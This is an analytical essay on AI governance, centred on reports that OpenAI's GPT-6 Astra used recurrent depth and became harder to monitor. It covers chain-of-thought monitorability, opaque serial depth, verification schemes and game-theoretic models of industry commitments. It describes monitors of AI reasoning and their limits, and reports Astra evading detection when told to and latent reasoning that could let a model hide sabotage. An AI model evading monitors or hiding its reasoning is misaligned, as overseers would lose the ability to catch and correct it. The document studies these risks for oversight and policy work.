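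In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying a model if tests showed the model might cross certain risk thresholds. It changed this promise in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* describes the new condition in two ways that aren't equivalent. One is that Anthropic doesn't have to stop if a competitor has already released a similar system, and the other is that it doesn't have to stop if it doesn't believe it is ahead of its competitors.

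The second version fits the race model, in which only a team with a clear lead has room to take precautions. But only one company can be ahead at a time, so if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one would ever have to stop, and none would if several were level. Anthropic blamed the pace of AI progress and the lack of federal regulation, and admitted that keeping its earlier approach too rigidly risked leaving it behind.

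Askell and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Under the later policies, a rival's lead or carelessness can instead be a reason to keep racing.

Companies don't always do what their policies allow. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said it did so at a competitive cost and without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which covers the statement, also reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

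In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have paused alone. OpenAI had just suffered a series of security failures, so pausing may have been in its own interest. Executives and employees may also care about more than profit, which is why Askell and colleagues treat a purely profit-seeking company as a worst case. Outsiders can't check how much either company lost, and both benefit from being seen to make sacrifices.

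A pause is also easier to accept than a lasting disadvantage. Six weeks is slightly shorter than the best model's usual lead, and a company that pauses can compete on equal terms again afterwards. A company that turns down a more efficient architecture is at a disadvantage for as long as its rivals use it.

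## What happened when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor?

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, citing an unnamed person with knowledge of the model's development. Over the next two days, safety researchers argued in public about whether OpenAI had crossed a line, and OpenAI's chief scientist tried to stop rivals from concluding that it had. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and acknowledged that it was harder to monitor than the previous model.

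The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the exchange in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Information reported that the technique had improved Astra's performance but would make less of the model's thinking visible. According to the article, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem with Astra itself, and people inside and outside OpenAI were more worried about what would happen once developers pushed the technique further.

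Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He gathered from the article that Astra still depended on written reasoning, but he mainly feared that OpenAI would scale the technique up until a model did nearly all its reasoning internally. He had just helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

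About four hours after the story appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said the reasons didn't depend on changes in architecture.

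Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report very bad if true, but later called Pachocki's figure "great news". Greenblatt also welcomed the figure but wanted to know much more.

### What OpenAI confirmed

Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that Astra used recurrent depth, but he promised more details of the architecture later. Other OpenAI researchers came closer to confirming the use of recurrent depth. They said the company had limited its use of this looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026).

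OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release. At medium reasoning effort, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on almost every test than it had with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote less. Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, though it persisted on a few tests. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Astra was also better than Sol at escaping detection when OpenAI told it to try.

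The UK's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

OpenAI and its critics disagree about why Astra became harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's lead author, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the change to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but thinks the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. He hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a company can reverse a design choice more easily than it can stop its models from getting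 smarter. In November, Pachocki's own team found that some architecture changes improve reasoning without written text, but this doesn't show how much of Astra's decline came from loops.

### Is a loop any worse than a deeper model?

Pachocki's defence depends on treating a loop as another way of adding layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this with a model of four layers. Data normally pass through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model then writes its next piece of text. If the data go through layers 2 and 3 three times instead, the path becomes

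1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

which is eight steps. An ordinary model with eight layers also takes eight steps before it writes anything, so it has just as much room for unwritten reasoning.

More generally, a model with *p* layers outside the loop and *b* layers inside it, which the data pass through *k* times, has a depth of

depth = *p* + *b* × *k*

In the example, that is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8.

GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. OpenAI never said how many GPT-4 had, but Astral Codex Ten supposes 120 and imagines that Astra reaches 180 with loops. Developers had been adding layers for years without protest, so on this argument another 60 shouldn't cause alarm merely because they come from reusing existing layers. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, likewise points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A model that does more computing before each word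 may need fewer written steps, but so may a bigger model.

Greenblatt replied that a looped model's depth can be adjustable. A model with 40 layers outside the loop and 60 inside has a depth of 220 with three passes and 1,840 with 30. To make an ordinary model that deep, a developer would have to build and train 1,840 separate layers, but the owner of a looped model might only have to change a setting. Pachocki's figure could therefore be true of Astra as released even if OpenAI could run it much deeper. Greenblatt asked whether Astra would perform better with more passes, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to scale up depth in the next model.

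There is some evidence for each side. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that Huginn, the small looped model described earlier, could run with 64 passes although it had trained on an average of 32. But later looped models have used fewer passes. Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, used two. This comparison comes from a research summary that an AI model wrote for the post. More passes also use computing power that could go to more written reasoning, and repeating a layer adds no new knowledge. The post's guess is that Astra makes three or four passes, and it concludes that a race to hundreds may not be practical.

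A model with at most twice the depth may also be able to do far more than twice as much unwritten reasoning. The same post cites research in which models needed only 1.3 times as many layers to solve problems twice as long without writing anything, though the researchers weren't very confident in the number. If that relationship held, doubling the depth would let a model solve problems about six times as long. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes an outside test of several OpenAI models and puts Astra at about seven times GPT-4's level and four times Sol's. The agreement between six and seven could easily be a coincidence, because looped layers probably help less than new ones and Astra differs from GPT-4 in many other ways.

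Geoffrey Irving, another co-author of the position paper, doubts that depth limits offer much protection. He asked specialists in circuit complexity, which studies what computations of limited depth can achieve, and they agreed that a limit has to be very low to rule much out. He considers a limit in the hundreds fake. His objection applies to ordinary deep models as well as looped ones, so it is an argument against relying on depth as a measure rather than against OpenAI's choice in particular.

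### Why some researchers objected to any loop at all

Many critics worried less about Astra than about the model after it. Hashim describes the view that weakening monitorability at all for the sake of performance is "crossing the Rubicon". If every company refuses to do it, nobody has to argue about how much weakening is too much.

Once a company has accepted some added depth, the remaining question is how much to allow, and every developer has a commercial reason to want slightly more. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and each of the next three models doubles the depth again, the last could be 16 times as deep as GPT-4 without any single step looking dramatic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that the risk of a slippery slope to a large number of loops seemed "super bad".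 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

A ban on loops would, oddly, forbid a looped model with a depth of 100 but allow an ordinary one with a depth of 200, which can do more hidden reasoning. Defenders of the ban can answer that ordinary layers are expensive to train, which slows down anyone who wants to add a thousand of them, and that loops remove much of that restraint.

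OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to defend the norm of keeping models' reasoning readable. Joshua Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always too fragile to rely on in the long term, so the industry shouldn't organise itself around keeping it. Yo Shavit, of the OpenAI Foundation, replied that even if it will eventually fail, that is no reason to break it before a replacement is ready. Shavit's argument is stronger if companies use the extra time to develop other ways of monitoring models, but Achiam's warning becomes more important if they treat readable reasoning as a lasting solution.

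OpenAI didn't break an agreement, because none existed. Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had put their names to the position paper by Korbak and colleagues the year before, but it was a set of recommendations by individuals. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the position paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. OpenAI did both. The case is therefore evidence of how a developer behaves when only an informal norm restrains it, not of whether OpenAI would have kept a firm promise.

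### What OpenAI stood to gain

Kahn reports that in some studies, looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. These figures are not for Astra, but if they held for a leading commercial model, a rival that refused to use loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same work, at a time when many business customers were complaining about the price of AI.

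The evidence from Huginn and Ouro points to a smaller gain, mostly in memory. According to one estimate quoted in the post on Astra's architecture, running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. A looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would then match an ordinary one with 10 trillion, despite being a little over a quarter smaller. That saving is useful, but a company could probably compete without it. Few could compete for long against a rival with a tenth of their computing costs. OpenAI hasn't published how much it gained.

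Kahn mentions that loops might also benefit developers by making distillation harder, because rivals can't copy reasoning that a model never writes down. OpenAI was already withholding its models' raw reasoning from the public, so the extra protection is probably modest.

OpenAI also had reasons to limit the technique. It depends on chains of thought to supervise its models, and it began monitoring every session in which outside users let Astra use tools, which it says takes significant compute. If the chains of thought become less informative, the same monitoring provides less safety. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. Mowshowitz thinks it would hold back irresponsible developers too, because few customers want a powerful system that nobody can supervise.

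A column in Mint nevertheless concluded that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had decided the commercial edge was worth pursuing and had "fired the starting gun" on a more dangerous race. OpenAI's decision to stop at three or four passes doesn't refute this, because that may simply be the most efficient number. If OpenAI would have used more passes without safety concerns, then it accepted a monitorability tax, giving up some performance to keep Astra easier to monitor. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without knowing how well Astra would have performed with more passes.

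### How a rumour can start a race

Companies respond to what they think their rivals are doing, so a false report can do some of the same damage as a real change. In the assurance game with five developers, a company should keep its models' reasoning readable only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that the others will. If a news story lowers its confidence from 90 to 60 per cent, it has reason to stop, even if the story is wrong. If it did stop, its rivals would have a real change to respond to.

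Several people at OpenAI saw this danger. Carroll said a race set off by a false belief that OpenAI's models reasoned in neuralese would be "incredibly stupid". Korbak said the day a leading company trained a truly unmonitorable model would be one of the darkest days in AI so far. He said he would love the companies to jointly commit to preventing this.

A denial has limited value here because a developer that had secretly abandoned readable reasoning would also want its rivals to keep theirs, and would offer the same reassurance as an honest company. In the same game, it would get 4 if the other four kept the measure and nothing if they dropped it. Pachocki's denial was more believable than most because he gave a number that anyone who had worked on Astra could contradict. It also helped that OpenAI published unflattering results two days later. But outsiders couldn't check the depth, and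 many of the people reacting no longer trusted the company.

In an essay of 6 September, *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki described his concern about where reasoning models are heading. Mowshowitz's post of the same title (2026) quotes him promising that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but saying that broader interventions are required. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and called for compulsory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

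OpenAI's promise about monitorability itself is less definite. The company says it won't accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is. Rivals therefore can't tell how close OpenAI is to the limit or use it as a standard for their own models. Kokotajlo had urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, and said this would take careful technical specifications as well as political will.

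The Turkish news site Mynet, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, relays a report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed recurrent depth. This is weak evidence that either company will use the technique, because companies would be expected to study a published idea that might save them money. Google DeepMind later said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but the model's greater capability could explain that even if it doesn't use recurrent depth. If either company adopts the technique, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because of Astra or would have done so anyway.

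## How can compliance be checked, and what does checking cost?

When Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, rivals had to take his word for it. Companies that sign an agreement will want better evidence, and the kind they need depends on what the agreement requires.

An architecture commitment is a promise not to build certain kinds of model, such as models that reason in internal numbers instead of in text. To check it, an inspector has to learn how the company designs its models, which is what the company most wants to keep secret. An outcome commitment is a promise to use only models that pass a test of monitorability. The inspector doesn't need to know the design but has to test every finished model, and the companies have to agree on the test. A disclosure commitment is a promise to report how monitorable a company's models are, without requiring them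 to meet any standard. Anyone can see whether the company has published a report, but not whether the report is accurate or covers every model.

Weak disclosure commitments already exist. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and released test data and code that other developers can use. It has also promised to publish results for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, so it could end the promise by deciding to rely on something else. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report results "as appropriate" once standard tests exist, which gives them even more freedom. Neither the promise nor the recommendation would stop a company from releasing a model with a very poor score.

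### Test the model or restrict the design?

In 2026, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger started an online exchange about how best to ban latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought. He proposed an outcome commitment, under which companies would use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out difficult sabotage in tests without a monitor catching it, even when the testers tried to bring out its full ability. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice. Hubinger suggested starting with something less than a full ban, such as a joint statement from the companies.

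He argued that latent reasoning and training on the chain of thought are bad almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. Some researchers expect little harm, either because people will learn to interpret a model's internal numbers or because the right training would lead models to write down more of their reasoning. Their models should pass the test if they are right, and otherwise the company can undo the change or build a better monitor. The commitment could therefore be much less burdensome for a company that expects large savings from latent reasoning, because it can keep the design if it finds another way to supervise it. The test would also detect a loss of monitorability caused by scale, which a ban on certain designs would miss.

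Another researcher replied that it is hard to win a dispute over a model that already exists, because the staff have worked on it for months and have strong reasons to use it. They could argue that the testers had pushed the model too hard or that the test didn't resemble real use, and the same dispute would return with every new model. Going back to an older architecture would mean training a new model, so the company would probably lightly retrain the existing one to improve its score. With an architecture commitment, the dispute happens earlier, when a company loses little by dropping a design.

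The same researcher objected that tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for. Someone who reads a chain of thought may notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for, so a company that relied only on tests would overestimate how safe its models were.

The evidence may also come too late. A new architecture might make little difference to unwritten reasoning at first but speed up its later improvement. For example, two designs might both be able to solve, without writing anything down, problems that take a person four minutes. If that time grows by half with each generation for one design and doubles for the other, they reach six and eight minutes after one generation, and 13.5 and 32 minutes after three. If the test can be wrong by a factor of two, the difference becomes clear only in the third generation, when the company may already depend on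 the faster-improving design.

Hubinger replied that it is easier to persuade a company to keep a design out of its next training run once there is clear evidence of harm than to persuade it to drop the design before anyone has shown harm. His critic agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would always arrive in time. OpenAI released Astra after measuring the decline in monitorability, which fits the critic's worry better than Hubinger's view.

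The critic also suggested combining an architecture commitment with a disclosure commitment, under which an outside party would approve the company's methods and see its unredacted results. Without a pass mark, a company has less reason to dispute the method. It could also report tests that are informative but too unreliable to determine whether it may use a model.

Choosing a pass mark would be difficult even for a simple test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score chains of thought from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow them and on whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It scored only hard problems that the tested model had solved. Of the five models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99 per cent of the maximum on both measures and the lowest-scoring model,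 Qwen3 235B, scored 97 and 95 per cent, so a pass mark of 90 per cent would have excluded none of them. Emmons and colleagues also say that their test measures how models reason by default and can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

A company required to reach a certain legibility score might train its models to write clean English, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The score would then rise while the reasoning became less honest.

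### Counting the steps between readable words

An architecture commitment needs a rule that works for designs nobody has invented yet. Counting layers isn't enough, because engineers can disagree about what a layer is. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something readable, such as a word in its chain of thought.

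The steps are counted by breaking the model down into simple operations on at most two numbers. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so they count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two totals. Adding 1,024 numbers the same way takes ten steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (one step), adds them up (two steps) and replaces a negative total with zero (one step). The output takes three steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore

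2 + 4 + 3 = 9

For an ordinary transformer, Sheffield and colleagues, who work at Redwood Research, give the approximation

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) and *S* is the number of tokens it can read at once. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling its width adds only 400 steps, while doubling its layers adds 8,900. If the model fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times before writing anything, its depth would be 8.9 million.

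This large gap makes the measure useful for an agreement. Among open models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by about 22 per cent a year. A limit of 34,000 would therefore allow about three and a half years of ordinary scaling while ruling out long stretches of latent reasoning. It would still allow some looped models. For example, the model with a depth of 8,900 could run all its layers three times, for a depth of about 26,700.

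A company can calculate the depth before training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does this in seconds, though it overestimates the depth by about 28 per cent. A careful calculation by hand can take several hours.

The result also depends on the counting rules. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their program, but Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 under slightly different rules. A company's figure is therefore of little use unless everyone uses the same method. This is another reason to report depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend.

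### What the depth measure misses

Someone has to decide which parts of a model's computation are readable before its depth can be measured. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, revises a whole block of text over many steps, passing both the text and internal numbers from each step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the material passed between steps is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable. Inspectors who agree on every detail of the design could therefore reach different conclusions about whether it broke an agreement, depending on whether they consider that material readable.

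Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases by looking at where the text comes from. They count it as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and the developer hasn't since added symbols without a human meaning or altered the model to treat the text as some other kind of data. Under this rule, DiffusionGemma is a deep model. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often understand what its internal numbers represent, but Sheffield and colleagues expect this to become harder as models grow.

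The rule can be applied before training because it ignores much of what happens during training. A chain of thought that drifts into gibberish still counts as readable, and so does one that the developer has trained to look good. A company could therefore keep its model's depth constant and still make the model's reasoning useless to a monitor. The measure can also miss the danger when many agents exchange unreadable data, because this exchange may add little depth.

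The measure sometimes makes a model look worse than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small calculation that adds 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. Each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't support dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They think a company in this position could justify an exception by revealing only a few facts, such as how much computing the extra steps use. An agreement would need someone to rule on requests for exceptions.

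The baseline matters too. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

### Redwood Research's proposal

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish verified information about the depth and monitorability of their models. The proposal would commit companies only to disclosure, with no maximum depth or minimum monitorability score, but it would give outsiders much of what they need to check stricter promises.

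Each company's reports would cover every general-purpose model it has that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes it never releases. If unreleased models were exempt, a company could use a model with unreadable reasoning for its own research while publishing good results for the models it sells. Companies would report the rough range of depths across these models, and ideally whether their agents exchange data that people can't read.

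Outside reviewers would interview employees instead of inspecting the design, and employees could also tell them about any false statements. For example, a reviewer could ask several engineers separately how many times data pass through a model's layers. To deceive the reviewer, the engineers would have to agree on a false answer and trust one another not to report it. Interviews and reporting work less well if only two or three people know the answer, or if employees own shares that would lose value if the deception were revealed.

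The reviewers would see the unredacted results of the monitorability tests, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Reviews would take place every six months, and a new method that produces a much deeper model could trigger an extra one.

Each company would also publish a policy on which designs it considers worrying and what evidence would convince it that one of them is safe. This partly answers the objection that companies will argue about a test once they have a model they want to use. They could still change their policies, but Redwood Research wants them to publish any changes.

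Two six-week reviews a year by eight people would cost about $920,000 at the wages assumed earlier for a transparency report. Running the experiments would add to this, but the total would probably still be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The greater risk is that reviewers might learn the company's secrets and pass them on.

Delaney and colleagues also advise governments to build verification infrastructure before deciding on a policy, because they expect governments to have little reason to regret it whether the monitorability tax turns out to be large or small. They sketch ways to verify compliance with voluntary agreements, domestic policies and international agreements. Their main concern is architectures that abandon the written chain of thought altogether, as one co-author explains in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*.

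### When inspection reveals too much

Countries that negotiate over weapons have long faced the same problem with secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected country would rather comply. It also must not reveal so much that the other country would rather use the information to attack or build better weapons. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the countries make no agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

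In their model, two countries can always find a workable level of inspection, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of value beyond whether each side is complying. They can inspect more closely until cheating is no longer worthwhile. A strong temptation to cheat therefore prevents an agreement only when closer inspection is itself dangerous.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

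Coe and Vaynman explain Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war in a similar way. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by then, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces because the inspections could have helped the United States overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. An AI company that refuses to show inspectors its designs may likewise be keeping its promises and protecting something else.

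A model's architecture is harder to inspect than a warship. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips can train readable or unreadable models. An AI company also wants to hide the architecture itself, which is what the inspector needs to check, whereas Britain wanted to hide its stocks of war material and not the aircraft themselves. An outcome commitment reduces this conflict because a test score shows how well a model performs but reveals little about how the company built it.

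Suppose an agreement is worth $100 million a year to a company, before subtracting the value of any secrets exposed by checks. A reviewer who sees only test results has a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation and exposes secrets worth $5 million. Interviews raise the chance to 50 per cent and the loss to $30 million, and full access to the designs raises them to 95 per cent and $150 million. If the agreement needs a 40 per cent chance of detection, interviews are enough and the company still gains $70 million. If it needs 80 per cent, the company must allow full access and loses $50 million by signing.

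The conflict should usually be milder between companies than between enemies. A company whose design leaks might lose a few months' lead, but the leak won't help anyone attack it militarily, and the design loses value once rivals make the same discovery. Companies can also sue a reviewer who breaks a confidentiality agreement, though a rival would still have the leaked information.

### Ways to check without seeing the design

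Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that reports only whether a country has complied. Redwood Research's reviewers would do something similar. Both sides have to trust the third party, but the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for spying. Someone who reviews an AI company might later work for a rival or depend on the inspected company for income.

In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and each worried that inspectors would learn about its other weapons. They partly solved this problem by narrowing the inspections. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time and proposed to inspect one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

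Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program could do a similar job for AI. A reviewer could run it on the model's code inside the company and leave with only the depth, but would still need evidence that the company actually uses that code. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a more ambitious scheme. It would put special verification hardware in data centres and use a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to run checks designed to keep each side's information private. Someone would have to build all this first, so it is better suited to a future treaty than to an agreement companies could sign next month.

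Outsiders can sometimes check compliance without the cooperation of those being checked. Satellites allowed the superpowers to count each other's missile silos, which made their first major arms agreement possible. Similarly, anyone with access to a released model can test how well it solves problems when it doesn't write out its reasoning. A sudden jump in this ability, like Astra's, would be a reason to ask questions, though it wouldn't reveal the cause. Outsiders can't run this test on unreleased models.

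Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to find agreements easier, because they have a harder time keeping secrets. AI companies leak, as OpenAI found when The Information reported Astra's design before the release. Leaks increase the risk of getting caught, but the confusion over Astra shows why companies shouldn't punish a rival because of a single news story.

### How often inspectors need to look

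A costly measure gives companies more to gain by cheating, so it requires faster detection, as in the repeated game described earlier. In practice, reviewers come at intervals and may miss a violation. Suppose they come every *m* quarters and have a probability *q* of catching a violation each time, and that a company starts cheating just after they leave. Complying then pays as long as

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*) × (1/*d*^*m* − 1)

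As before, *R*, *T* and *P* are a company's quarterly earnings from complying, from cheating and after the agreement collapses, and *d* is the discount factor. With *R* = 10, *P* = 6 and *d* = 0.9, reviewers need at least these chances of catching a violation at each visit:

| Defector's payoff, *T* | Review every 3 months | Review every 6 months | Review every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3% | 6% | 13% |
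| 14 | 11% | 23% | 52% |
| 18 | 22% | 47% | Not possible |

An annual review that misses most violations is still enough to deter a company that would gain little by cheating. If cheating raises the company's payoff to 18, the six-monthly reviews that Redwood Research suggests would have to catch almost half of all violations to deter it, and annual reviews would not deter it even if they caught every violation.

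If companies expect the race to end soon and *d* falls to 0.7, reviews every six months can't sustain the agreement, even when the payoff from cheating is only 14. Reviews every three months could if they caught 43 per cent of violations.

The formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of success. If a company has deceived the reviewers once, the same trick will probably work again, so more frequent reviews may help less than more thorough ones. But more thorough reviews expose more secrets, which could make the agreement unacceptable to the company with the best design.

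Reviewers have more time to catch a violation that takes long to prepare. A company has to develop and train a new architecture before profiting from it, so a review that covers prototypes might discover a banned design before then. But a company can make some looped models run more passes by changing the settings, which it could do the day after the reviewers leave. Sheffield and colleagues think the most important figure to track is the greatest depth that a company uses in practice. They add that it could help to know the greatest depth at which the model would still work well. Reviewers could also use that figure to see how much a company could gain by changing the settings.

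## When is a voluntary agreement between companies enough?

Delaney and colleagues would choose between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements by weighing the monitorability tax against the benefit to society. A company may accept a small loss to protect its reputation or keep a promise to its rivals. It probably won't accept a large one unless a government forces it to, and a government has little power over companies abroad.

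| Own cost and rivalry cost | What each company prefers | Suitable mechanism | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.3 | To adopt whatever its rivals do | Shared norms and published evaluations | Adopting alone already pays |
| 0.5 and 2 (assurance game) | To adopt if it can count on the others | Conditional pledges, with disclosure | A lone adopter loses 1.5, but each company gets 4.5 if all adopt |
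| 3 and 2 (prisoner's dilemma) | To stay out while the others adopt | Inspections and penalties, usually under domestic law | A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 2 |
| 8 and 2 | That nobody adopts | Domestic law, if the public gains enough | The companies lose 3 each even if all comply |

If an important rival is abroad, a law that binds only domestic companies may also need an international agreement behind it.

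The total cost to a lone adopter isn't enough to choose a mechanism. Suppose a measure has an own cost of 2.5 and no rivalry cost. A company that adopts it alone loses 1.5, as in the assurance game. If all five companies adopt it, each gets 2.5, but a company that stays out while the other four adopt gets 4. These companies need enforcement because each does better by staying out, whereas companies in the assurance game mainly need confidence in one another.

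Research could also make a weaker mechanism enough. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* asks technical researchers to find cheaper and easier ways to train models with readable reasoning, without making the models less capable. In the game, cutting each company's own cost from 3 to below 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

### Norms for measures that cost little

When companies benefit from adopting a measure regardless of what their rivals do, they need little more than a shared idea of good practice. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum offered one for readable reasoning. It recommended that developers publish evaluations, use architectures that need written reasoning, avoid training the chain of thought to look nice, and consider monitorability scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs.

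The Forum qualified its advice on training and architecture with the words "all else equal" and said that other considerations might override several of its recommendations. Its example is process supervision, in which a developer grades the steps of a model's reasoning. This may make a model safer even if it makes the reasoning less informative. But a company could just as easily cite speed or price as the overriding consideration. The norm therefore works best when readable reasoning puts a company at almost no competitive disadvantage. If the disadvantage is large, the company can abandon readable reasoning without clearly breaking the norm.

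OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum, released Astra seven months later. It published unflattering monitorability results, as the Forum recommends. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the advice on architecture, because Astra still writes out long reasoning and outsiders don't know how much performance its loops added. OpenAI has since published data on its models' perplexity over time, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called "an excellent sign". Norms about publication may last longer than norms about design because publishing a number puts a company at much less of a competitive disadvantage than restricting its designs.

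Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards however large the tax is, partly to strengthen the norm. They also want outside researchers to find ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail.

### Pledges that take effect when rivals join

In the assurance game, every company would like to adopt the measure but is afraid to go first. A conditional pledge addresses this fear because each company promises to adopt the measure only once enough rivals have made the same promise.

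Suppose the pledge takes effect only when all five developers have signed. A company that signs gets 4.5 if the others sign too and 0 if they don't, while one that refuses gets 0 either way. A company can therefore sign without knowing what its rivals will do. Under an ordinary promise, it would have to be more than 75 per cent sure that they would all follow.

The number of signatures required makes a large difference, because adopters do better as more companies join them:

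| Developers that adopt | Each adopter's payoff in the assurance game | Each adopter's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff of each developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 3 |
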